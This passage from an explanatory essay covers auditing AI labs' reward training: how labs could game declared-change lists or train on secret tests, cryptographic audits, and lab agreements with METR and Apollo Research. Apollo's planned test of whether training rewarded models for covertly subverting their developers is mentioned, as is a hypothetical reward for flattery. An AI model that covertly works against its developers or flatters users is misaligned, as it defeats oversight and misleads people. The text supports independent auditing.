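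The lab could still have used a trial run with another seed to learn what changes to expect. Trial runs are a normal part of development, and a lab that sees a side effect in one should report it. But a side effect the lab predicted and accepted is different from a change it wanted. The list could therefore have separate columns for aims and expected side effects. For each aim, the auditor could ask for a supporting document from before any trial run, such as a rule in the lab's published specification or a complaint from users.

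A lab could also get around the rule by making its list long or vague. If it listed 200 possible changes, few of the changes an auditor found would be missing from the list. The auditor can discourage this by reporting how many listed changes did not appear, and by rejecting entries that don't state both a direction and a size.

Even a precise list covers only the traits on it. Showing that a lab's reward as a whole follows its published principles is much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes verifying that a developer trained a model to follow a particular constitution or specification as an open problem, especially if the method has to protect the developer's secrets.

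### Secret tests and confidential data

If the auditor sends test pairs to the lab's servers for scoring, the lab can read them. This can't affect a version the lab has already fixed with a hash, but the lab could train the next version to pass. The auditor can prevent this by running the weights on a machine the lab can't inspect. If the lab won't release the weights, the auditor can mix the test pairs with many irrelevant ones and write new tests for each version. The auditor can also keep some pairs unused. If a later version does much better on the used pairs than on equally difficult unused ones, the lab has probably trained on the used ones, even if by accident.

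The lab's rubrics and users' conversations need protection too. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises.

Cryptography may eventually allow an auditor to check data without seeing it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. An auditor can later ask for the result of a calculation on the hidden material. In the invented case, the auditor could have asked, without reading any conversations, how often labellers rejected answers that advised seeing a doctor, although someone would first have had to tag those answers. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs too slow for practical training. They cite one system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters,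 while many reward models have billions.

### What labs have agreed to

Several labs have recently begun to give auditors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can show evaluators information that it can't publish, including details of training, and that METR will publish its conclusions about risk. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

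OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they got less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. METR plans to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using the model's responses and checkpoints from different stages of training.

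Apollo Research will carry out the assessment closest to a reward audit, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. One of the claims they will test is that "Training did not incentivize subversion", meaning that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers. They will have access to relevant training data, checkpoints and records of interventions in training, and will publish a report on training incentives. Testing this claim would not establish whether a reward changed as intended, because a new reward for flattery or goblins would not contradict it.

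Apollo's terms also show how hard it could be to publish findings about intention. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an employee might explain that a change in reward was an accident when no document records this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not what the employee said.
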